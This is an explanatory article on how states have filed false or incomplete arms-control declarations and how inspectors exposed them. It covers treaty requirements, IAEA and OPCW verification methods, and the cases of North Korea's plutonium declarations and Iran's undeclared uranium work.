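# False and incomplete national declarations in arms control and how they were exposed

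## What a national declaration is and how one can be false

A national declaration is a state's formal account of its weapons, materials, sites or past programmes, required by a treaty or a UN resolution. Much of arms control starts from these declarations, and inspectors visit the listed places to compare what they find with what the state declared. These declarations can be badly wrong. Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, has declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies declarations under the Convention, reported in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that more than 100 other places may have been involved.

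Other states have filed false or incomplete accounts of nuclear material, biological weapons and missiles. Some were exposed by laboratory samples, and others by purchase records, defectors, captured papers, intelligence on missile tests, an attack with the weapon itself, or a new government that opened the files. Honest declarations have also drawn suspicion, and in 2002 several governments wrongly judged that Iraq's declaration hid weapons. Whether a declaration is false depends first on what the state had to include, which varies a good deal between agreements.

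### What states must declare, and by when

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies declarations of nuclear material. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, and all of these agreements follow one model text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. The state must first send an initial report, which lists all its nuclear material subject to safeguards as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The report is due within 30 days of that date. The state must then report any changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Ore still in the mine or the mill is exempt, and full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The initial report shows only what the state held on one date, so a state can complete it without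 explaining how it acquired the material.

Chemical weapons declarations must go back much further. Under Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days from the day the treaty binds it to declare every chemical weapon it owns or has on its territory, with quantities and precise locations. It must also declare any production plant it has had at any time since 1 January 1946, any transfer of weapons or production equipment since that date, and any laboratory or test site built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons. A state that destroyed all its chemical weapons decades ago can therefore still file an incomplete declaration by leaving out the factory that made them. *A. Declarations*, a part of the Convention's Verification Annex, requires the coordinates of each storage site and a diagram of its bunkers. The treaty allows a state to leave out weapons that it buried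 on its own territory before 1977 and has not dug up, or that it dumped at sea before 1985.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes. Resolution 687, of April 1991, gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, and its material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraq's first answers were poor, and in August the Council adopted Resolution 707, which demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" (FFCD) of each banned programme, including past work. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected the non-nuclear programmes until 1998, wanted this history to help decide what to monitor. In a report circulated as a *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it explained that inspectors inside Iraq should watch most closely the production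 methods that Iraqis had already mastered, while import controls should concentrate on whatever Iraq would have to buy abroad. Both required knowing what Iraq had achieved and who had supplied it. Iraq also had to update its declarations on dual-purpose equipment every six months.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They made their first declarations in a memorandum signed together with the treaty, which listed their missiles, launchers and bases as of 1 November 1987. They had to give each other updated figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force in June 1988, and again after each six-month period. Each government checked the other's data itself, without an international agency.

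### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if its entries are true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Inspectors know how to check correctness, even if the work is slow. They count shells, weigh containers and read serial numbers. For nuclear material they draw up a material balance, a comparison of what a state acquired or made with what it used, destroyed and still holds. In IAEA practice the sum for each accounting area is:

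material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If the measured stock is 108, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, and inspectors have to work out whether measurement error could explain the gap. Now suppose the same state has separated another 10 kilograms in a building it never declared. Those 10 kilograms are in neither the books nor the measured stock, so the discrepancy is still 2 kilograms.

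Checking that a declaration is complete therefore requires a search, which can prove the declaration incomplete by finding one hidden bomb but can never prove it complete. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, conceded in the 1990s that no system of safeguards can give absolute assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, as the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Inspectors can look for the signs that such activities would leave, and become more confident as they continue to find none. Leads usually have to come from outside the declaration. The OPCW's Director-General told Rozei (2025), for *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria*, that his staff had reached that figure by combining Syria's own declaration with their investigators' work and with information from member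 states and the new Syrian government.

For about 20 years, IAEA inspectors verified declared material at declared plants, one plant at a time, and hardly searched for anything undeclared. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a state under safeguards, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. Blix later compared the earlier approach to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

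Lawyers still disagree about whether the IAEA had the right to look beyond the material a state declared. Rockwood argues that it always did. The model agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to see that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and its drafters rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to the material that a state reports. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this a revisionist reading that dates from the aftermath of the Gulf War and contradicts what IAEA officials used to believe. Rockwood seems to have the better case on the text and the drafting history, and the agency's board took the same view when it asked for checks on completeness in South Africa in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. But the critics are right about how the system worked. A state's own list largely decided where inspectors went, partly because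 of the model agreement itself. Under the agreement, routine inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points" in known facilities, and the earlier inspections that test the initial report go to places where that report, or the inspections themselves, indicate nuclear material.

If the critics are right, a state with only the basic agreement could refuse to discuss an unlisted site. The IAEA's main remedy has been the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text the board approved in 1997. States that accept it must give inspectors wider access and submit an expanded declaration, which the IAEA says covers all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle.

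### How a declaration fails

Declarations go wrong in at least five ways:

- The state leaves something out. Until July 1995 Iraq denied to UNSCOM that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme.
- The state lists the right activity with the wrong figure. North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign at its reprocessing plant, in 1990, and the IAEA's analyses pointed to several.
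- The state gives a false purpose for a real site. Iraq presented Al Hakam, its main germ weapons plant, as a factory for animal feed.
- The state gives a false account of destruction. Iraq declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles on its own, when it had destroyed 83.
- The officials who write the declaration do not know the facts, or get them wrong. Syria's present ambassador to the OPCW, whose government inherited the old regime's weapons, doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, as Flatoff reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

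The missile figure shows how a state can use claims of destruction to hide things. Iraq had destroyed banned items without inspectors present, which is called unilateral destruction and breached Resolution 687. Once the items are gone, a state can adjust the number it claims to have destroyed until its material balance closes. According to the United Nations note of 1995, Iraq inflated the total to conceal that it had been making engines for Scud-type missiles itself. UNSCOM then had to re-examine all of Iraq's declarations of unilateral destruction. It pressed for the original orders and field reports, since papers written at the time are harder to adjust than a total in a declaration.

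Inspectors rarely see directly which of the five they are dealing with. They see a discrepancy, which is any difference between the declaration and what they measure, read or hear, whatever its cause. A clerical error can produce one as easily as a lie can. In an IAEA statement on North Korea in April 1993, Blix told the Security Council that many errors occur in reporting and that closer investigation normally clears them up. In North Korea it had cleared up some minor inconsistencies, but the major ones remained after months of questions. Whether a discrepancy survives investigation is a reasonable test for deception, but an imperfect one, because a state that has lost its records may be just as unable to explain itself as a state that is lying.

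### What inspectors may do about a doubt

Those who doubt a declaration usually begin by asking the state to clarify it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state must clarify any of its reports on request. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a more elaborate procedure. One member state may question another directly, and the other has 10 days to answer. It may also send the question through the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, which must forward it within 24 hours. The other state again has 10 days to answer. If the asking state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask the Council to seek a better one, and the Council may have experts examine the available evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special session of the full membership.

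Inspectors can also take samples. The IAEA may make its own measurements of declared material and obtain duplicates of the operator's samples. Swipe sampling is more useful for finding omissions. Inspectors wipe surfaces, and a laboratory analyses the particles for signs of undeclared material or activity, according to the Congressional Research Service report *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Interviews sometimes reveal undeclared work too. In Syria, the OPCW has since March 2025 questioned former weapons experts, taken samples and visited undeclared sites with the support of the new authorities.

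Visiting an undeclared place is much harder when the government objects, and the four regimes have very different rules for it. Resolution 687 let UNSCOM itself choose additional sites to inspect. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could go only to places that the two sides had listed. For everything else, each government relied on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of checking compliance.

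The IAEA may request a special inspection when it considers the information from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, inadequate for the agency to do its job. The inspection can extend to places outside the routine list, but the model agreement requires the two sides to consult first, and access comes "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, or the board can declare that access is essential and urgent. Beyond that, the agency can only report the state to the Security Council. In February 1993 the IAEA for the first time formally requested a special inspection of undeclared sites, two of them, in North Korea. North Korean officials replied that both were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The board backed the request, North Korea still refused, and by April the matter was before the Security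 Council. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, insisted that a state cannot exempt a site by calling it military. He was right on the law, but his inspectors still did not get access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's counterpart is the challenge inspection, which is far stronger on paper. Any member state may request one at any location, declared or not, in any other member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. The Verification Annex, in the copy on the FAS website, requires the inspected state to bring the team to the edge of the site within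 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The inspected state may still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and may offer an alternative to full access, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The procedure has been rehearsed, including in a trial inspection in the United States that the OPCW announced in the summer of 2001. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies responded with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

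The rules may partly explain why governments are reluctant to request challenge inspections. Only a government can request one, however strong the suspicions of the OPCW's own staff. The accuser must hand over the information behind its concern, which may mean exposing an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and may consider making it pay for the inspection. The accused may have up to two days between the notice and the inspectors' arrival at the site, which is long enough to drive away a few truckloads of munitions, though probably not to remove every trace from a factory.

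## Nuclear samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration

In 1991 the IAEA officially knew of only one place in North Korea that needed safeguards, a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. The former weapons inspector David Albright says in *Presentations by David Albright* (2000) that North Korean officials came to the chief inspector's room late one night during an agency visit and told him about several more, including other reactors and a plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May.

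The disputed entry in North Korea's declaration concerned plutonium. To obtain plutonium for a bomb, a state irradiates uranium fuel in a reactor, then dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. North Korea had been running a suitable reactor since 1986 at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, and called it the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output. It declared that a few fuel rods had been damaged there, and that the Radiochemical Laboratory had reprocessed them in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, yielding about 100 grams of plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives slightly more exact figures of about 130 grams in the rods and about 90 grams recovered. That would be roughly 70 rods, from a reactor designed for about 8,000. The IAEA's standard figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms, so by this account North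 Korea had far too little plutonium to make one.

The plant was very large for such a modest result. It was 180 metres long and six storeys high, and American officials thought it could eventually process several hundred tonnes of fuel a year. North Korea told Blix, who visited in May, that it had gone straight from a 1975 laboratory experiment, which produced a few grams, to this plant. Western officials considered that possible, though some suspected a hidden pilot plant.

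### What the samples showed

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the radioactive waste from the Radiochemical Laboratory. They also wiped the insides of its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. The plant's operators were willing to help but had no proper way to reach the most radioactive waste, so they improvised. North Korean officials later said some of the operators had received excessive doses of radiation. The IAEA sent the samples to its own laboratory in Austria and to others in Europe and the United States.

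North Korea probably did not know what the samples could reveal. The IAEA had only just acquired these techniques, because of its work in Iraq. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by the American government laboratory PNNL, the IAEA veteran Demetrius Perricos recalls that the North Koreans readily agreed to each request for a swipe. They were not obliged to at the time. By July 1992 the results contradicted the initial report in three ways.

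The plutonium had the wrong dates. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After t years a fraction e^(−0.0484t) of the plutonium-241 is left and the rest has become americium. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, then R = e^(0.0484t) − 1, and the time since purification is:

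t = ln(1 + R) / 0.0484 years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three swipes from the summer of 1992 gave ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.155. The formula gives ages of about 1, 2 and 3 years, so somebody purified plutonium in 1991, 1990 and 1989. Albright reports that the IAEA's real analyses pointed to the same three years, but North Korea had declared only the work in 1990.

The method assumes that purification removed all the americium, that neither element has since entered or left the sample without the other, and that the sample comes from a single batch. The americium also decays, but its half-life of over 400 years makes this effect negligible here. If some americium survived purification, the plutonium looks older than it is. A mixture of batches appears to have an age between theirs. For example, equal parts of the one-year-old and three-year-old material above have a ratio of about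 0.10 and appear to be two years old. These errors could perhaps make a 1990 campaign appear to date from 1989. They do much less to explain the 1991 date, since leftover americium can only make plutonium look older. North Korea could have purified the same 90 grams again in 1991, which would have reset the plutonium's apparent age without requiring more fuel. The dates alone were therefore strong evidence of more than one campaign, but not of more plutonium.

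The plutonium isotopes in the samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. When fuel stays longer in a reactor, more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but does not change the proportions of its isotopes, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should match. The IAEA found a different share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes than in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. Blix compared the waste and the plutonium to gloves from different pairs. The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, as well as more waste.

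The IAEA also calculated from the isotopes that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea had claimed. More heavily irradiated fuel contains more plutonium per tonne, so this too suggested that the declared total was too low.

North Korea replied that the IAEA had misunderstood. It said that old waste from the 1975 experiment, which had used fuel from the research reactor, had mixed with the new waste and changed its mix of isotopes. It also said that the agency had not accounted for an uneven arrangement of control rods, which had left some of the fuel in the reactor much less irradiated than the rest. Both explanations are physically possible. Some American and IAEA officials believed that the explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies if one accepted North Korea's description of how it had run the reactor, for which it supplied few records.

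Neither explanation accounted for the glove box samples. Old waste can get into a waste tank, but it has no obvious route into a glove box used for purified plutonium, and uneven irradiation does not change the separation date calculated from americium. Repeatedly purifying one batch also could not have left behind plutonium with different mixes of isotopes. On this evidence, North Korea's initial report was wrong about the number of reprocessing campaigns and very probably left out some plutonium.

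### Grams or kilograms

The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had left out of its declaration, because the isotope ratio in a drop of waste is the same whether the plant separated 10 grams or 10 kilograms. The inspectors had two scenarios. In one, North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it admitted, which would add a few tens of grams at most. In the other, it had taken many more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor and might have several kilograms. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), a team of senior officials told North Korea in January 1993 that they could not rule out either one.

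Outside analysts began with the reactor and asked how much it could have made. For a reactor of this type, Albright uses the formula:

plutonium per year (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

where P is the heat output in megawatts and C is the fraction of the year for which the reactor runs at full power. With a heat output of 25 megawatts and the reactor running 80% of the time, the answer is about 6.6 kilograms a year. Few people thought that the reactor had run so well, particularly in its first years.

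A better estimate depends on a shutdown of the reactor in 1989. US Defense Secretary Les Aspin said in December 1993 that it had lasted 100 days, long enough to remove some of the fuel. Another American official later said it was closer to 70 days. Judging by similar British reactors, North Korea might have been able to unload about half the core in 70 days, or more if it had two refuelling machines. Albright therefore assumed that it had removed between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel. The IAEA's samples indicated an irradiation level at which each tonne holds 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, so the removed fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms. Albright concluded that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

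Estimates of North Korea's plutonium were weak because the shutdown showed only that it had had the opportunity to unload the core. Albright himself warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to underestimate a bomb programme. American officials did not always distinguish between having plutonium and having bombs. In the 1990s they usually said that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Early in George W. Bush's presidency they claimed that it had the weapons, and in January 2003 the CIA returned to the older wording, as the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* describes. The samples supported only the IAEA's estimate of "grams or kilograms", which was less useful to a government deciding what to do.

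### Two disguised waste sites

Finding the missing waste was one way to determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating them produces far more waste. In the IAEA statement of April 1993, Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres. At that rate, the declared 100 grams would have left about 20 cubic metres of waste, while 10 kilograms would have left about 2,000, most of an Olympic swimming pool. Storing such quantities requires tanks and a building.

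The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two places at Yongbyon where the waste might be. One, now usually called the Old Waste Site, appeared to belong to the research reactor. Early pictures showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, the same layout that other Soviet customers, including Iraq at Tuwaitha, used for their waste. In 1992 North Korea covered the structure with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Inspectors had seen only a declared waste store across the road, which was new and had hardly been used. They could have used samples from the older site to test the claim about the waste from 1975.

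Building 500 mattered more for estimating how many kilograms of plutonium North Korea had separated, because it stood about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed a two-storey building, but only one storey was visible in later ones because earth had been piled against the lower storey. North Korea had also dug two trenches between the buildings in the winter of 1991–92, possibly for pipes that carried liquid waste.

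IAEA officials had already been inside. In May 1992 North Korea had invited them to visit any site, declared or not, and in September they asked to see this one. According to Albright, their hosts drove them to a coal plant farther south on a Friday and told them they could not visit the site they had asked to see, but changed their minds over the weekend. On Monday 14 September, after the officials had been made to leave their equipment at the checkpoint, soldiers escorted them through what looked like a one-storey military store. They noticed freshly moved earth around the walls but found no sign of a lower floor, and some later doubted that it was a waste site. The visit shows that an inspection without instruments or samples may reveal little.

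The IAEA then asked to return and take samples from below the floor. North Korea withdrew its open invitation and objected that the agency was using information from a hostile country. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites, which North Korea refused. To make his case, Blix took the unusual step of showing the satellite pictures to the agency's board in a closed session. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It blamed a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and accused the IAEA secretariat of acting on fabricated intelligence. Withdrawal takes three months, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, according to a United Nations document from that September.

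North Korea's complaint about intelligence had some basis, because the pictures came from a government that was technically still at war with it and had chosen what to hand over. But the inspectors' doubts had begun with North Korea's own plutonium and waste, and the pictures only suggested where to look next. If the pictures were fabricated, a few samples from under Building 500 could have helped to show it.

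The IAEA has never sampled either site. In March 2023, commercial satellite images showed digging at the Old Waste Site, which had been used for little except occasional farming for three decades. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that North Korea might be about to demolish the structure or build over it. It said that either step would make the country's past plutonium work harder to verify.

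### The reactor fuel of 1994

The fuel in the reactor could provide more evidence. If North Korea's account was true, nearly all of it had been there since 1986, but if North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, it had been there for only five years. The total amount of plutonium would not distinguish the two cases, because the reactor had run badly at first and much better later. Albright calculated that the reactor could have produced a core containing 17 kilograms by running at full power 25% of the time since 1986, or 45% of the time since 1989. The IAEA therefore wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from chosen positions and measure them later. The positions were essential because fuel at the centre of a core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel at the edge.

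In May 1994 North Korea started to unload the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had requested. It let inspectors watch most of the work but would not let them select rods. It had said the job would take two months, but with a new machine and crews working around the clock, it removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the IAEA announced that selecting the rods had become impossible. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample rods from the cooling pond instead. The inspectors declined because nobody would know where in the core those rods had been. Later in the decade American technicians sealed the rods in steel canisters. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on North Korea at the US Department of Energy, said the North Koreans kept trying to mix up the rods during this work.

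If its first core had still been in place, North Korea could have cleared itself by handing over those few hundred rods, so the haste counts against it. But the haste does not prove a secret unloading in 1989, because a weak state that wanted its enemies to fear it might have a bomb would also have had a motive to destroy the record.

The unloading brought the United States and North Korea close to war. In October 1994 they signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its initial report until the main nuclear components of the new reactors were due to be delivered, and those components never arrived. The IAEA and North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues, according to the agency's history of the case. The agency calculated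 in 2000 that it would need three to four years of full cooperation to verify the 1992 report, and it has never managed to do so.

### The declaration of 2008

The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, reprocessed the stored fuel and in October 2006 tested a nuclear device. In February 2007 it promised the other members of the six-party talks (the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea) that it would declare all its nuclear programmes. The promise was part of a political agreement, and there was no treaty procedure for checking the declaration.

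Dawn reported that in May 2008 the American diplomat Sung Kim brought home 18,822 pages of North Korean records in 314 volumes. They were daily logs, production notes and receipts from the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. North Korea had provided very few such records in 1992. Kim told reporters that the papers appeared to be complete, according to The Washington Times (2008), though his experts had yet to translate them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, thought that outsiders could establish North Korea's plutonium production with high confidence. But he added, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*, that they would also need to measure the isotopes in the waste and the plutonium stuck in the plant's equipment.

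North Korea submitted its declaration on 26 June 2008, reportedly listing 30.8 kilograms of separated plutonium. Other reports give about 37 kilograms, apparently because they include plutonium still in the reactor's fuel. According to NTI's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium*, Albright estimated that the fuel held 6 to 7 kilograms, which would account for the difference. American intelligence estimates went as high as 50 to 60 kilograms. The declared figure was low, but it fell just inside the range that Albright's institute considered possible, so the figure alone could not show that the declaration was false. Albright was more puzzled by North Korea's claim to have used only 2 kilograms in its 2006 test, when his institute had estimated 5. A bomb with so little plutonium is very hard to make, though the explosion had been small.

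*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2008) recounts that the declaration reportedly did not give the number of North Korea's bombs or say where it made and stored them. It also omitted uranium enrichment and the reactor that North Korea was suspected of helping Syria to build. American negotiators had apparently accepted these gaps in April. In a separate confidential document on enrichment and Syria, North Korea merely acknowledged that the United States had concerns. So the American government had knowingly agreed to an incomplete declaration, hoping to settle the plutonium question first.

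Even that required samples, and Albright especially wanted to study the graphite in the reactor. North Korea had changed the fuel several times but never the graphite, which retains traces of all the neutrons that have passed through it. Inspectors could therefore have used it to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made since 1986 and to check the figures from both 1992 and 2008.

In July the United States proposed inspections anywhere in North Korea, including military sites. North Korea refused and stopped disabling its plants. In October the two sides agreed to inspections at Yongbyon, with visits elsewhere only by mutual consent, and the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. American officials said the deal allowed inspectors to take samples and bring them home, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear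 Sampling*. That part was not in writing, and in November North Korea's foreign ministry said the country was bound only by the written text. In December North Korea refused to add sampling to the text. By April 2009 the monitors had left.

North Korea handed over nearly 19,000 pages but would not allow samples, apparently because of its experience in 1992. That year it had let inspectors wipe its glove boxes, and it had spent years dealing with the result. Whoever keeps a logbook can choose what to write in it, and without physical evidence, experts can only check its entries against one another.

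### Uranium on the papers

In June 2008 the Washington Post reported that American analysts had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the papers North Korea had handed over. Reuters' *New doubts seen on NKorean nuclear plan* and many other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Post's unnamed sources. Better support came later from the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, which treats the discovery as established and describes a similar one in 2007. North Korea had handed over a piece of imported aluminium tubing to show that the tubing was not for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on it.

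The particles were probably real, but their origin was disputed from the start. Pakistan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, and uranium from that equipment could have contaminated both the tubing and the papers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed because it dated one particle to about three and a half years earlier, which would be too recent for the Pakistani equipment and would mean that North Korea was enriching uranium itself. The Energy Department replied that this particle was an outlier and that Pakistan remained a possible source. Officials had briefed Albright, who described the dispute to the Post, and Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009) discussed it.

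The Energy Department had the stronger technical case because uranium is far harder to date than plutonium. One common method measures the thorium-230 formed as uranium-234 decays, but uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years. In three and a half years, about 16% of plutonium-241 atoms decay, compared with only about one in 100,000 uranium-234 atoms. A particle a few thousandths of a millimetre across therefore contains very little thorium to count. Arms Control Wonk quotes the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, which thought it extremely difficult or even impossible to date small particles only a few years old.

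North Korea's 2008 declaration came with a letter denying that the country had, or ever would have, a highly enriched uranium programme. In 2009 North Korea announced that it was enriching uranium for reactor fuel. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges, which it said it had built since April 2009. American intelligence agencies judged that it could not have done this in under 20 months without extensive earlier work or foreign help, and that it had probably been pursuing enrichment for a long time. If so, the 2008 declaration left out an existing programme. North Korea could argue that the letter was literally true, because it denied only *highly* enriched uranium and the hall was supposedly making reactor fuel. But North Korea had promised to declare all its nuclear programmes, which included enrichment for reactor fuel.

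None of this shows where the particles on the papers came from. They were correctly taken as a sign of uranium enrichment in North Korea, but they may have come from somewhere else. North Korea no longer hides its enrichment. Kim Jong Un has publicly shown off its centrifuge halls, and 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes a new building at Yongbyon that is probably another enrichment plant.

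## Traces of uranium and a stolen archive in Iran

IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium in Iran five years before American analysts found uranium on North Korea's papers. The inspectors made more progress in tracing the source because Pakistan eventually handed over the kind of equipment that Iran blamed for the traces.

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including a large one at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, asked Iran about this in September but did not visit until February 2003. Iran then declared two plants at Natanz for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7%. The pilot plant would hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the commercial one more than 50,000.

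Iran could argue that it had broken no rule by keeping quiet about Natanz. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first in a long series of written reports, Iran's arrangements with the agency dated from 1976 and required design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. The board had asked in 1992 for notice as soon as a state decides to build a plant, but Iran accepted this only on 26 February 2003, a few days after ElBaradei's visit. The argument was rather weak, because Iran fed uranium into its first Natanz centrifuge on 25 June, about four months after declaring the plant, which was less than the required 180 days. Still, the IAEA did not list Natanz among Iran's reporting failures.

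In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds, which it acknowledged only in February 2003, after the supplier had confirmed the shipment to the IAEA. Iran said it had not needed to report the import because the amount was below one "effective kilogram", a safeguards unit equal to ten tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA replied that this threshold applies only to the requirement to give advance notice, so Iran still had to report the import.

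Part of the shipment was uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges enrich as a gas. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one cylinder was too light, and Iran conceded that 1.9 kilograms were missing. Officials blamed leaking valves and a hot storeroom in a research reactor building. According to the IAEA's report of February 2004, inspectors took swipe samples from the storeroom at Iran's request and found particles of the compound. The particles seemed to support Iran's explanation, but the agency still considered the leak technically implausible. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges. It later attributed the particles in the storeroom to leaks from other bottles, which the agency did not believe either.

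### Swipes at a renovated workshop

The tests had taken place at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran belonging to Iran's atomic energy organisation. In February 2003 Iran said that it had made centrifuge parts there but had never tested centrifuges with uranium anywhere. It said its engineers had started in 1997 and relied on published information and computer simulation. IAEA centrifuge experts came in June and concluded that nobody could have reached the level of development they saw at Natanz that way. In August, according to the IAEA's report of that month, Iranian officials said that the programme had begun in 1985 and that a foreign intermediary had supplied drawings around 1987, but they still denied any tests with uranium.

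Inspectors had been trying to take swipe samples at the workshop since the spring. In March Iran kept them out of one building, saying it was a store and no keys were available. When they took samples in August, Iran had considerably altered the premises. Officials said they were turning a store into a laboratory. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), and neither matched anything Iran had declared.

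The IAEA gave Iran the results on 16 September, just after its board had set a deadline of the end of October for Iran to correct its account. In early October, Iranian officials told inspectors that the Kalaye centrifuges had been scrapped. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye, and it later said that it had reached an enrichment of 1.2%. At the end of October, officials showed inspectors the centrifuges that they had described as scrapped.

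The renovation partly succeeded, though. In a November 2004 report, the IAEA called it an attempt at concealment and complained that inspectors had been unable to see the equipment in place or take samples around it. They had particles from the room but could not tell which machine the particles came from.

### What a particle can show

Inspectors wipe a surface with a small cloth. At the laboratory, technicians remove the dust from the cloth, pick out particles that contain uranium, and analyse them one by one. These particles are often only about a thousandth of a millimetre across. In a common method, an instrument fires a beam of ions at a particle to knock atoms out of it, then sorts the atoms by mass to measure the proportion of each uranium isotope.

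Measuring particles separately matters because a mixture hides its ingredients. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, 999 of them natural and one enriched to 54%. If the laboratory dissolves them all together, it gets:

0.999 × 0.72% + 0.001 × 54% ≈ 0.77% uranium-235

A dust sample containing a few particles of highly enriched uranium can look barely enriched when measured as a whole. Analysing those particles individually shows that someone has made highly enriched uranium, but not where. Other isotopes give further clues. Uranium-236, for example, forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a raised level suggests that the enrichment plant used uranium recycled from reactor fuel.

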